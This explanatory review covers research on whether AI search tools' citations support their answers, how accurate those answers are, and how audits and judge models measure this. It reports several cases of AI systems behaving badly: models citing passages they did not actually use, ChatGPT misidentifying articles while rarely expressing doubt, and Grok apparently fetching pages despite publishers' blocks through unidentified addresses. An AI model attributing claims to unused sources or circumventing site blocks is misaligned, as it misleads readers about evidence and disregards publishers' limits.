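In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answers came from memory by taking a date or number that appeared in both an answer and the retrieved passages, replacing it with a false one in every passage, and asking again. A model that gives the false value must have used the passages, and one that repeats the original probably relied on memory. When they changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* from 1977 to 1952, a Qwen model still wrote 1977 and cited three passages. Given passages that dated the first iPhone to 1967, it wrote that Apple released the phone on 29 June 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the date was wrong.

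The five Qwen models drew more of their claims from memory as their size increased, from 1.2% of the claims that the test could classify for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate of the six models tested, at 15.7%. The four models that cited regularly attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation did not show that the model had used a page.

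These rates depend heavily on how far the false value is from the true one. In the main test, Abbas and colleagues shifted dates by 18 to 40 years. When they shifted them by only 2 to 5 years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, the second-largest of the five models, and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the largest. The lower figures are better estimates of ordinary reliance on memory, because rejecting a wildly wrong date is reasonable. An early version of the test also left the original values in passage titles, where the models could read them, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

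In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the altered value from the page and the value it had learned in training, with a warning that the source looked wrong. This would be more useful to a reader than an answer that gave only one value and didn't mention the conflict.

Checking whether the cited page supports a claim won't normally reveal that the model answered from memory, because the model has cited a page that agrees with its answer. Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at identifying claims made from memory. They see this as confirmation, but the experiment is weaker evidence than the reasoning above. They had removed the remembered value from every passage, so the cited page contradicted the claim, and a good checker should have noticed. The result mostly shows that these checkers are poor at spotting a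 changed date.

Researchers can run all the models in these tests themselves, and the underlying models date from 2024. Nobody outside the companies can easily alter the pages that ChatGPT or AI Overviews read during a search, so there are no comparable rates for the products most people use. The rise with size among the Qwen models could mean that larger models rely more on memory, but Abbas and colleagues tested none above 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

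### Pages read but not cited

The opposite problem occurs when a page contributes to an answer but receives no link. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines 13,929 answers from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers date from March and April 2025 and come from 11 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar. For each answer, the paper calculates an *attribution gap*, the number of relevant sites the system visited minus the number it cited.

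| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant sites visited (median) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Sites cited (median) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution gap (median) | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no site visited | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

GPT-4o's perfect score is probably misleading. Strauss and colleagues had to rely on the search logs each company disclosed, and OpenAI's seemed to list little beyond the pages the answer cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from its log, which suggests that OpenAI had trimmed the log, although the model may have reproduced some of those addresses from its training data. A gap of zero can also mean that the system never searched.

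OpenAI now offers developers a list of what it describes as every page the model consulted, and notes that this list is often longer than the list of citations. The gap between pages consulted and pages cited can therefore be larger for the same answer when it is measured from the full list instead of a trimmed log. As a result, a company that publishes honest logs will look worse on this measure than one that hides them.

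Strauss and colleagues may also have missed some of Gemini's citations, because they counted only links and numbered references within the text, whereas Google's interface returns citations as separate data. A year later, Chen and Koudas found the reverse ranking, with no citation in 16% of Gemini's answers and 96% of Perplexity's. But they counted only web addresses linked in the answer, which may have left out Perplexity's numbered references. Neither study reliably shows which company credits its sources best today.

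The gap seems to depend on design. Strauss and colleagues could compare models on identical questions because LMArena gives each question to two models. Each extra site visited was associated with 0.19 to 0.45 extra citations, depending on the model. Versions of Sonar alone covered almost that whole range, so the settings a company chose mattered more than which company it was.

A gap between the number of pages a system opens and the number it cites may not be a fault. Strauss and colleagues call the gap exploitation, arguing that publishers need credit for the material that AI systems use. But they assumed that every site in a log was relevant, and did not test whether the model had used it. Suppose the system behind the bridge answer opened ten pages. Six repeated the engineers' figure, and two were about other bridges. If the system cites only the engineers and the newspaper, the gap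 is eight, but the reader loses nothing. Citing all ten would close the gap but make the answer harder to check.

If the system instead cites the engineers and one of the pages that copied them, the gap is still eight, the same as for the first answer, even though the system no longer cites the only page with the opening date. This is a fault because the reader can't check the date and the newspaper that supplied it gets no credit. Publishers may also object to the first answer, since a site that helped confirm the length gets no visitors from it, but that dispute is more about payment than about whether the citations are honest.

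Telling the cases apart requires evidence of what each page contributed. *ProvenAI* (2026) proposes removing one page at a time to see whether the answer or its citations change. If removing an uncited page makes the opening date disappear from the answer, the system should have cited that page. But the test can miss a page that should have been cited. If two newspapers gave the date, removing either one would change nothing, even if the model had learned the date from them. Abbas and colleagues found that measures based on removing passages were only slightly better than chance at showing whether a claim came from the pages or from the model's memory, and they suspect that such duplication is partly why.

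## Measuring whether cited pages support the answer

Anyone can read a cited page and see whether it supports the answer, but it is hard to find out whether the model used the page. To measure support, researchers split the answer into claims, fetch the text of the cited pages, label each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed, and combine the labels into a rate. Early studies paid people to do the reading. Most recent ones use a judge model, a language model that checks claims against sources, because a single audit can involve tens of thousands of claims.

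### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines the two standard measures. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement. A system can raise its recall by citing many pages after every sentence, but its precision will be low if most of those pages don't support the sentence.

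Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement. They held that every statement about the world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic", and exempted only sentences such as a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. If a sentence cites two pages and each supports only part of it, both citations count towards precision as long as the pages together support the whole sentence.

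Suppose a system writes five sentences about the Ostrey footbridge.

| Sentence | Linked pages | What the pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Ostrey footbridge is 212 metres long." | City engineers | The length | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "It opened in May 2019 and cost 9 million euros." | Newspaper; council accounts | The date in one, the cost in the other | Yes | 2 of 2 |
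| "It replaced a ferry." | Public library | Nothing about the bridge | No | 0 of 1 |
| "Cyclists can use it." | None | | No | |
| "Would you like directions?" | None | | Needs no support | |

Four sentences need support and two have it, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the four citations count, so citation precision is 75%.

The same answer can get quite different scores under other reasonable rules. The second sentence contains two claims, so counting claims instead of sentences raises recall to three out of five, or 60%. Suppose the newspaper report also mentions cyclists. Under the original rule, the fourth sentence still counts as unsupported because it has no link of its own. If any page cited in the answer may support any claim, recall rises to four out of five, or 80%. The answer still fails under a rule that requires support for every claim.

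### The first tests

Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023, and paid 34 people to judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. YouChat lowered the average share of fully supported sentences because it often cited nothing, and its share was only 11.1%. The other three systems ranged from 58.7% to 68.7% and averaged 65%.

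Recall also varied by type of question. It was 63.4% for real Google queries with a short answer on Wikipedia, and 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, which rarely have an answer that a system can copy from one page.

The earlier observation that useful-looking answers had weaker support also comes from this test. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and how useful people found the answers. The four engines' average scores alone reproduce that figure, so it probably reflects how these products differed in early 2023 and is weak evidence about answers in general.

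In medicine, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to check whether cited pages supported models' answers in their SourceCheckup project, described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on two medical reference sites and a Reddit forum, and five models answered them in January 2024. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared every statement with every page the answer cited, because it was often unclear which page went with which statement. Three doctors checked 284 of these statement-page pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

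The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models and 800 questions. For GPT-4o with web search, the cited pages did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of responses had at least one unsupported statement. Across the seven models, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported.

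The figures in that wide range are shares of whole responses, although at least one version of the paper by Xu and colleagues describes them as shares of statements. The range also includes models that had no web access and wrote addresses from memory. In the 2024 version, only 40% to 70% of the addresses from such models led to a real page. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

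More recent medical studies don't always measure support. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, which tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on a dental specialty exam, checked whether references were genuine. In one of its GPT-5 conditions, about 62% of citations to journal articles passed in full, compared with 36% of citations to books. *When fluency outpaces provenance* raises the question of whether a source of health information that exists and supports the claim is also adequate for the user's situation. For example, a study of adults may fully support a sentence about a dose but be the wrong source for the parent of a small child.

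### AI Overviews in spring 2026

Xu and colleagues ran the largest check of AI Overviews, covering 98,020 claims from 7,491 answers to trending searches. A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each answer into individual claims, compared each claim with the full text of every page the answer cited, and gave it one of five labels.

| Label | Example from the study | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
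| Clear support | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, and a cited page confirms it | 84.6% |
| Vague support | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m., a time that a cited page gives only for the 2025 ceremony | 4.4% |
| Sources conflict | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024, but one cited page gives 2023 | 1.4% |
| Contradicted | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a cited page explains that it will loop around without entering orbit | 2.7% |
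| Not addressed | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival, but no cited page mentions AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues call inconsistent with the cited pages. In their introduction, they report that cited pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1% of claims. Cited pages contradicted only 2.7% of claims outright. For the other 1.4%, at least one cited page supported the claim, and the error may be in another page.

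A claim that no cited page addresses may still be true. It may come from the model's training data or from a page that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Amani and colleagues found that a substantial share of claims in chatbot answers could be traced to such uncited pages. Readers can't confirm such a claim by following the answer's links.

A small share of claims lacked support, but because an AI Overview contained 13 claims on average, only 41.9% of the answers had support for every claim. Unsupported claims clustered in some answers. If they had been scattered at random, only about 22% of answers would have had none. In 2.7% of answers, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims.

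Cited pages supported claims about health most often, at 94.8%, although the health sources were not unusually good. On Xu and colleagues' credibility scale, which runs from 0 to 1, health sources averaged 0.737 and sports sources 0.748, yet support for claims about sports was only about average. This fits the finding that source quality and support were largely independent.

Some of the 11% comes from limitations of the method. The program did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, so it could not count any support they provided. About 60% of the claims labelled contradicted or not addressed came from answers that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, which is very unlikely, the overall rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the program fetched the page. The measured rate of support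 was only 48.2% in the climate category, which consisted mostly of weather searches.

The judge model also missed some claims. In a hand check of 100 answers, it had extracted 83% of the facts that people found. The 11% figure therefore excludes the missed claims, which could have had better or worse support.

### Oumi's test and the disputed 56%

Oumi, a start-up that builds AI models, reached a much harsher verdict in a test for the New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how the company typed questions from SimpleQA into Google. SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 short factual questions and answers for testing language models. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each AI Overview gave the right answer, and HallOumi++, a model it built for the purpose, to check whether the cited sources supported each sentence.

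In early 2026, when AI Overviews ran on Gemini 3, Oumi could assess 1,609 of them. Of these, 630 were correct and fully supported, 842 were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, and 137 were wrong. The sources supported 67% of the 4,876 individual claims. Oumi counted an AI Overview as correct if it gave the right answer to the question asked, and did not check whether any other facts in it were true.

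Oumi also compared Gemini 3 with Gemini 2, which it had tested in late 2025, and this comparison produced the study's best-known result. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the New York Times article, reports that 37% of correct answers had incomplete support with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* repeats this. But in Oumi's chart, both figures are shares of all 158 answers in the comparison, including the wrong ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%.

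| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, Gemini 2 and then Gemini 3, as reported in the press | 85%, then 91% | 4,326 searches |
| Correct, Gemini 3 | 91% | 1,609 AI Overviews |
| Correct and fully supported, Gemini 3 | 39% | 1,609 AI Overviews |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim, Gemini 3 | 52% | 1,609 AI Overviews |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim, Gemini 3 | 57% | 1,472 correct AI Overviews |
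| Claims with support, Gemini 3 | 67% | 4,876 claims |
| Correct, Gemini 2 and then Gemini 3 | 89%, then 94% | 158 questions tested on both |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim, Gemini 2 and then Gemini 3 | 37%, then 56% | 158 questions tested on both |

The mix-up makes little difference, since more than half of the correct answers had an unsupported claim whichever count is used. The small sample matters more, because with only 158 questions, a measured rise of 19 percentage points could plausibly reflect a true rise of about 8 to 30 points. Support probably got worse between the two tests, but Google may have changed other things besides the model in those months.

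Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. According to Webb, Google prefers its own version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and corrects wrong answers. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 percentage points, and questioned whether Oumi should have to test a Google product on a Google dataset.

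Webb's reply deals fairly well with the errors in SimpleQA, which affect only the accuracy figures because a wrong answer key doesn't change whether a web page supports a sentence. Webb doesn't address Google's other objection, that the questions don't resemble what people search for. The Decoder notes that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong in a preliminary round, so SimpleQA is harder than ordinary searching by design. Google's version draws on the same questions, so similar scores on both can't show that either resembles real searches.

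### Why one study finds 11% and the other 33%

The unsupported share of claims was three times as high in Oumi's study as in the one by Xu and colleagues, although both tested the same product within a few months of each other. One likely reason is that they used different questions. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which concern events that many websites are covering that day. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, such as the year a particular musician joined a hall of fame, and few pages may state them.

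The two teams also gave their judges different amounts of text. Many links in AI Overviews contain a *text fragment*, an instruction that makes the browser jump to a passage and highlight it. Oumi's judge read only these passages, along with page titles and addresses, and Oumi excluded any AI Overview that had other kinds of links. Xu and colleagues' judge read the passages and the rest of the page. Suppose a link leads to a highlighted sentence about the length of the Ostrey footbridge, and the opening date appears two paragraphs down. A claim about the date would fail Oumi's check but pass Xu and colleagues' check.

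Webb used fragments because Google presents them as its sources, though he concedes that the model may have seen more. Checking the fragment shows what a reader can confirm at a glance, while checking the whole page shows what a patient reader could confirm.

Oumi also counted fewer claims per AI Overview, about 3 compared with 13 for Xu and colleagues. Answers to SimpleQA questions may be shorter, but the studies also seem to have divided answers differently. Webb describes Oumi's check as working sentence by sentence, whereas Xu and colleagues split sentences into single facts. A sentence fails if any fact in it lacks support. If each fact had an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, then 30% of sentences with three facts would fail. This alone could produce most of the gap between the two studies' results, although nobody has published how many facts Oumi's sentences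 contained.

Most of the disagreement disappears when we count whole answers. Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of AI Overviews. In Oumi's data the share was between 52% and 61%, depending on how many of the 137 wrong answers also had an unsupported claim. The studies' questions and methods were too different for one to count as a replication of the other, but both suggest that someone who tries to confirm everything in an AI Overview from its links will fail more than half the time.

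Webb's headline calls half of AI Overviews untrustworthy, and his text calls unsupported claims hallucinations. Both words are too strong for what Oumi measured. An AI Overview can give the right answer, cite pages that support it, and still fail because of an unsupported detail in its last sentence.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The two studies also used different judge models, and judges make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a supported claim that the judge labels unsupported, and a *miss* is an unsupported claim that it labels supported. These don't normally cancel out, but if researchers know how often each happens, they can work back from the observed rate to the true one:

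true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

If a judge labels 33% of claims unsupported, as Oumi's did, and it wrongly flags 10% of supported claims and misses 3% of unsupported ones, the true share of unsupported claims is (0.33 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.03 − 0.10), or about 26%. In a set of 1,000 claims, about 264 would be unsupported. The judge would catch 256 of them and wrongly flag 74 of the 736 supported claims, for a total of 330 flagged claims, or 33%.

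False alarms distort the measured rate most when unsupported claims are rare, because the judge then has more supported claims to flag by mistake. If the same judge had flagged 11% of claims, the true rate would be only about 1%. A judge that can identify a system with many unsupported claims may therefore be too inaccurate to measure the rate in a system with few.

The 10% and 3% in this example are assumptions. Webb reports a hand check of 25 correct AI Overviews, in which HallOumi made no "false positive" judgements and about 3% "false negative" ones. He doesn't say whether a positive is a supported or an unsupported claim. The corrected rate is 34% under one reading and 31% under the other. Oumi's figure would stay well above 11% with errors of the size Webb found, or even with the much larger ones in the example.

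Xu and colleagues checked their judge by having two people relabel the claims from 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each of the five labels. The people agreed with 98 of the verdicts, including all 60 that reported a problem. This suggests that false alarms were rare, but the check may have been weak for claims labelled "not addressed". According to the paper, the two people worked from the pages that the judge had matched to each claim, and the judge was instructed to match no pages to claims with this label. If the two people didn't search the other cited pages, they couldn't have found support that the judge had overlooked.

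Both of the judge's errors overstated support, and both were among its 40 verdicts of clear or vague support. If these two claims lacked support, and 5% of all such verdicts were wrong in the same way, the true rate of unsupported claims would be about 15% instead of 11%. The increase would be smaller if one of the two should have been rated "vague" instead of "clear".

Researchers usually have to estimate an LLM judge's error rates from claims that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend publishing the rate corrected for these errors, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the estimates. Rogan and Gladen proposed the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

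The margin of error depends far more on how many claims people label than on how many the judge labels. In the example with a corrected rate of 26%, if people had labelled 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims to estimate the judge's errors, the margin would be about 5 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' formula. With 25 of each, it would be about 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 37%. Running the judge on ten times as many answers would hardly narrow either range. Labelling more supported claims by hand would help most, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's false-alarm rate.

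*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the corrected rate becomes unstable when the denominator in the correction is small, as it is with a poor judge. If a judge makes each kind of error 40% of the time, the denominator is 0.2, so a shift of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by five. Researchers can reuse one set of human labels for several systems only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them, and it may well miss more when the answers are longer or the topic is unfamiliar.

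The formula also treats the human labels as correct. The doctors in SourceCheckup often disagreed about whether a page supported a statement, so some apparent judge errors may instead be human errors or reasonable disagreements.

### Long research reports

Several companies also offer "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a report with dozens of citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as such agents on demanding research questions. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of citations where the page supported the specific claim ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper calls this measure "factual accuracy", but the judge checked only whether the cited page supported the claim,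 not whether the claim was true.

Cited pages supported answers less often when models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models confuse their sources when they have too much to combine.

Their scoring rules may also account for some of the fall. The program compared each claim with one cited page at a time and failed the pair if any part of the claim was missing from the page. Two pages that each confirm half of a sentence would both fail, although Liu and colleagues would have counted both. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If agents that search more write denser sentences or cite more pages for each sentence, their scores would fall even if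 a reader could still confirm every claim.

Other tests of research agents give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 doctoral-level tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These tests use different models, tasks and scoring rules, so readers can't use scores from different tests to rank companies' agents. Comparisons within a single test are safer because every system gets the same questions, rules and judge.

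## Measuring accuracy and tracing errors to their cause

An answer can match its cited pages and still be wrong, so researchers test accuracy by writing questions whose answers they know and counting how many the system gets right. The score depends on which questions they ask, whether the system chooses from a list of answers or writes its own, whether it can search, and how they score questions it declines to answer.

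Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, using news that was a few hours old. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC News services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's articles into 25 questions a day, each with five options, about details such as a date, a figure or the location of talks. Six models answered all 2,100 questions through their companies' APIs with web search on, giving 12,600 answers.

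| Model | All questions | US and Canada | Hindi | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 0.0% |

Four of the six models scored above 90%. On an earlier test based on weekly news quizzes, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024, although those questions were all in English and less fresh. Gemini 3 Flash came first on questions it had written. It led Grok 4 by less than one percentage point, and Suzgun and colleagues accept that writing the questions could have given it an advantage of about that size.

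### Picking from a list or answering freely

People ask chatbots about the news without giving them answers to choose from. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the models one day's questions both with five options and without, and three judge models graded the free answers. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without them, so the error rate more than doubled. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points and GPT-4o mini lost 22, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. The multiple-choice scores above 90% are therefore best read as upper limits on how accurately the models answer open-ended questions.

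Multiple-choice options can lead a model to the correct answer despite an error in its working, as one of GPT-5's answers shows. The question asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, which the BBC gave as about 6,240 per 100,000 people. GPT-5 found 357,053 licences and a population of 5,130,251, but miscalculated the rate as 6.05 per 100 instead of 6.96. It then chose the option closest to 6.05, and that option was correct. Without the options, it would probably have given a wrong number.

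### What search adds

Suzgun and colleagues also turned search off for the US and Canada questions. The models then scored between 51% and 61%, compared with 89% to 97% with search. Guessing may help explain why the scores without search were so high for events that took place after training ended. Random guessing would score 20% on average, so a model that could answer 45% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would score about 56%. Models can also rule out implausible options, so the share they could answer without guessing may be below 45%.

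Free-form answers better show how little a model can do from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) contains questions about news from November and December 2025 that usually require several articles to answer. Without search, leading models scored between 10% and 21.5%, and some of their correct answers were educated guesses. For example, several models inferred from the CIA's history of covert operations abroad that it had probably carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.5% without search on *LiveNewsBench*, but 74.3% on FreshQA, an older set of questions about facts that change. A high score on an old question set may therefore mainly reflect what the model remembers.

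With search on, the choice of search tool can matter as much as the choice of model. On *LiveNewsBench*, GPT-5.2 scored 74% with a tool that Zhang and colleagues built and 90% with OpenAI's own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' tool but only 40% with Anthropic's. The companies' tools did not have the same limits on searches, and the researchers could only speculate about the cause.

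*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that turning search on lowered accuracy on two standard sets of questions, one about social bias and one about safety. Such questions mostly call for judgement about a described situation, so web pages may only distract the model. On the safety questions, the chat interface scored 84.4% with search and the API scored 80.6%, although the API had scored higher than the chat interface without search.

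Some published comparisons of accuracy with and without search use different questions for each. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scored 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search, but these scores come from separate parts of Google's benchmark. Isolating the effect of search requires testing the same model on the same questions both ways.

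### When a system declines to answer

Suppose one system answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another answers 75 and gets 70 right. The first scores higher if refusals count as errors (80% to 70%), but the second scores higher if they are left out (93% to 80%). The first also gives users 20 wrong answers, compared with 5 from the second. Suzgun and colleagues marked "I could not find" as wrong in their free-response test, so a model got no credit for abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer.

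*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes an early test that recorded refusals separately. Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free ones but also made more errors, mainly because they declined less often.

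The 60% is how often the tools failed to identify the source of a pasted excerpt, though people sometimes quote it as the share of all AI answers that are wrong. Few people ask that kind of question, and a tool could get it wrong but still correctly answer an ordinary question about the same event. The comparison with ordinary search also favoured Google, because the Tow Center used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its top three results. The test showed that the tools often failed at a task a search engine could do, but it did not show how the two would compare on randomly chosen excerpts. All eight tools have changed a great deal since the test.

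### Why the answers were wrong

Suzgun and colleagues had three judge models sort all 1,497 errors from the February test by cause.

| Cause | What happened | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | The search found nothing useful, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| Source divergence | The model answered from a related page with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Answer formatting | The model had the right information but gave its answer in a faulty form | 137 | 9.2% |
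| Inference override | The model put its own reasoning above the evidence it found | 123 | 8.2% |
| Entity misbinding | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 67 | 4.5% |
| Reading comprehension | The model found the right page but misread it | 49 | 3.3% |
| Temporal misalignment | The model confused dates or used old information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Qualifier binding | The model dropped a word such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

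A retrieval failure seems to explain Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answer to a question about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The question was when a town councillor learned that his wife was safe. By his account, reported by the BBC, it was after 17:00, but Gemini did not find that account. It found that the shooting began at 13:20 and the lockdown lasted more than two hours, and answered 15:30.

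In source divergence, the search succeeds but leads to the wrong page. BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant mariners were Indian. When asked for that share in Hindi, GPT-5 answered 10% and cited a shipping website. English-language sources give a similar figure of 10–12%, and a reader who followed the link would probably find that the page supported the 10% answer.

The two largest causes account for 71.5% of the errors, so Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval, rather than reasoning, is the main weakness. The five causes in the table that involve misusing evidence, from inference override to misreading, add up to 289 errors, or about 2% of all answers. But searching and reasoning are hard to separate, since the model writes the queries and decides which pages to trust. The labels are also rough, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and for 141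 errors each judge chose a different cause.

Formatting errors partly reflect the test. On a multiple-choice question about which government department housed India's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5's explanation named the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D, but its submitted answer was A. A person reading the explanation would have learned the right answer.

Some cases of source divergence may not be errors, because the answer key uses whatever the BBC reported. The BBC gave the audience for Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show as 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro found that figure given for the whole game and answered 135 million for the show, as several other outlets had reported. The BBC put the average audience of *Dawson's Creek* at about six million, while Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season and was marked wrong. Counting every answer labelled as source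 divergence as correct would raise overall accuracy from 88.1% to 92.0%, which is an upper limit because many of these answers were wrong.

When a system already has the right article, it rarely contradicts that article. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports on AI browsers' summaries of news articles. The articles fully supported 82.8% of the summary sentences and contradicted 2.5%. This fits the idea that finding the right article is harder than summarizing it accurately, although the remaining sentences, roughly one in seven, contained something the article did not support.

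### Why Hindi scores were lower

Accuracy was 79.3% for the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. Every model did worst in Hindi. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was close to that in English, so the lower Hindi score does not reflect a general drop in accuracy outside English.

The models can read Hindi. Without search, GPT-5 scored about 58% on the English-language US and Canada questions and 60% on the Hindi ones, which suggests that comprehension was not the problem. Search added 31 points to its score on the US and Canada questions but only 15 on the Hindi ones.

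Suzgun and colleagues think the models often ended up on English pages with different details, as GPT-5 did with the mariners. Models from all four companies made similar substitutions. English Wikipedia was the most cited website for Hindi questions, but it received only 3.1% of citations, or about one for every 15 answers. Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi-language outlet, received 2.2%. The ranking across the whole study is stronger evidence, since nine of the ten most cited websites were mainly in English, although five of the six services publish in other languages.

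Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the models answered questions about these less accurately in every language. But Hindi still trailed when the researchers compared only education stories. They also sent every query from servers in the United States, and someone searching from Delhi might get more Hindi pages.

### Publishers that block AI companies

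A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. The file has no legal force, but many companies respect it. The BBC uses it against AI companies and has threatened Perplexity with legal action for copying its articles. These measures probably explain much of the variation in how often the models cited the BBC, which ranged from 28.5% of answers for Grok 4 to none for Claude. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok may be more likely to collect pages despite publishers' objections. They cite a security firm's finding that one request to Grok for a page led to 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, none of which identified itself as Grok.

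*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) may understate the rates for the two Gemini models. Gemini's API returns Google redirect links that hide the final address, so the researchers could not always tell which site the model had cited.

Blocking makes a test based on BBC articles harder for companies that comply with the block, but it doesn't explain the whole ranking. Claude never cited the BBC and still answered 90.4% of questions correctly, so most of the facts were available elsewhere. Blocking also affects which outlets readers see. Suzgun and colleagues cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, in which ChatGPT's answers about UK news never drew on the BBC.

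Licensing deals did not guarantee accurate credit, at least in early 2025. In the Tow Center test, ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had a partnership with OpenAI. Perplexity's free version identified all ten from National Geographic, which had blocked Perplexity. CJR notes that blocked articles can also reach a chatbot through copies on other sites. For example, ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, even though USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler.

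### Questions with a false premise

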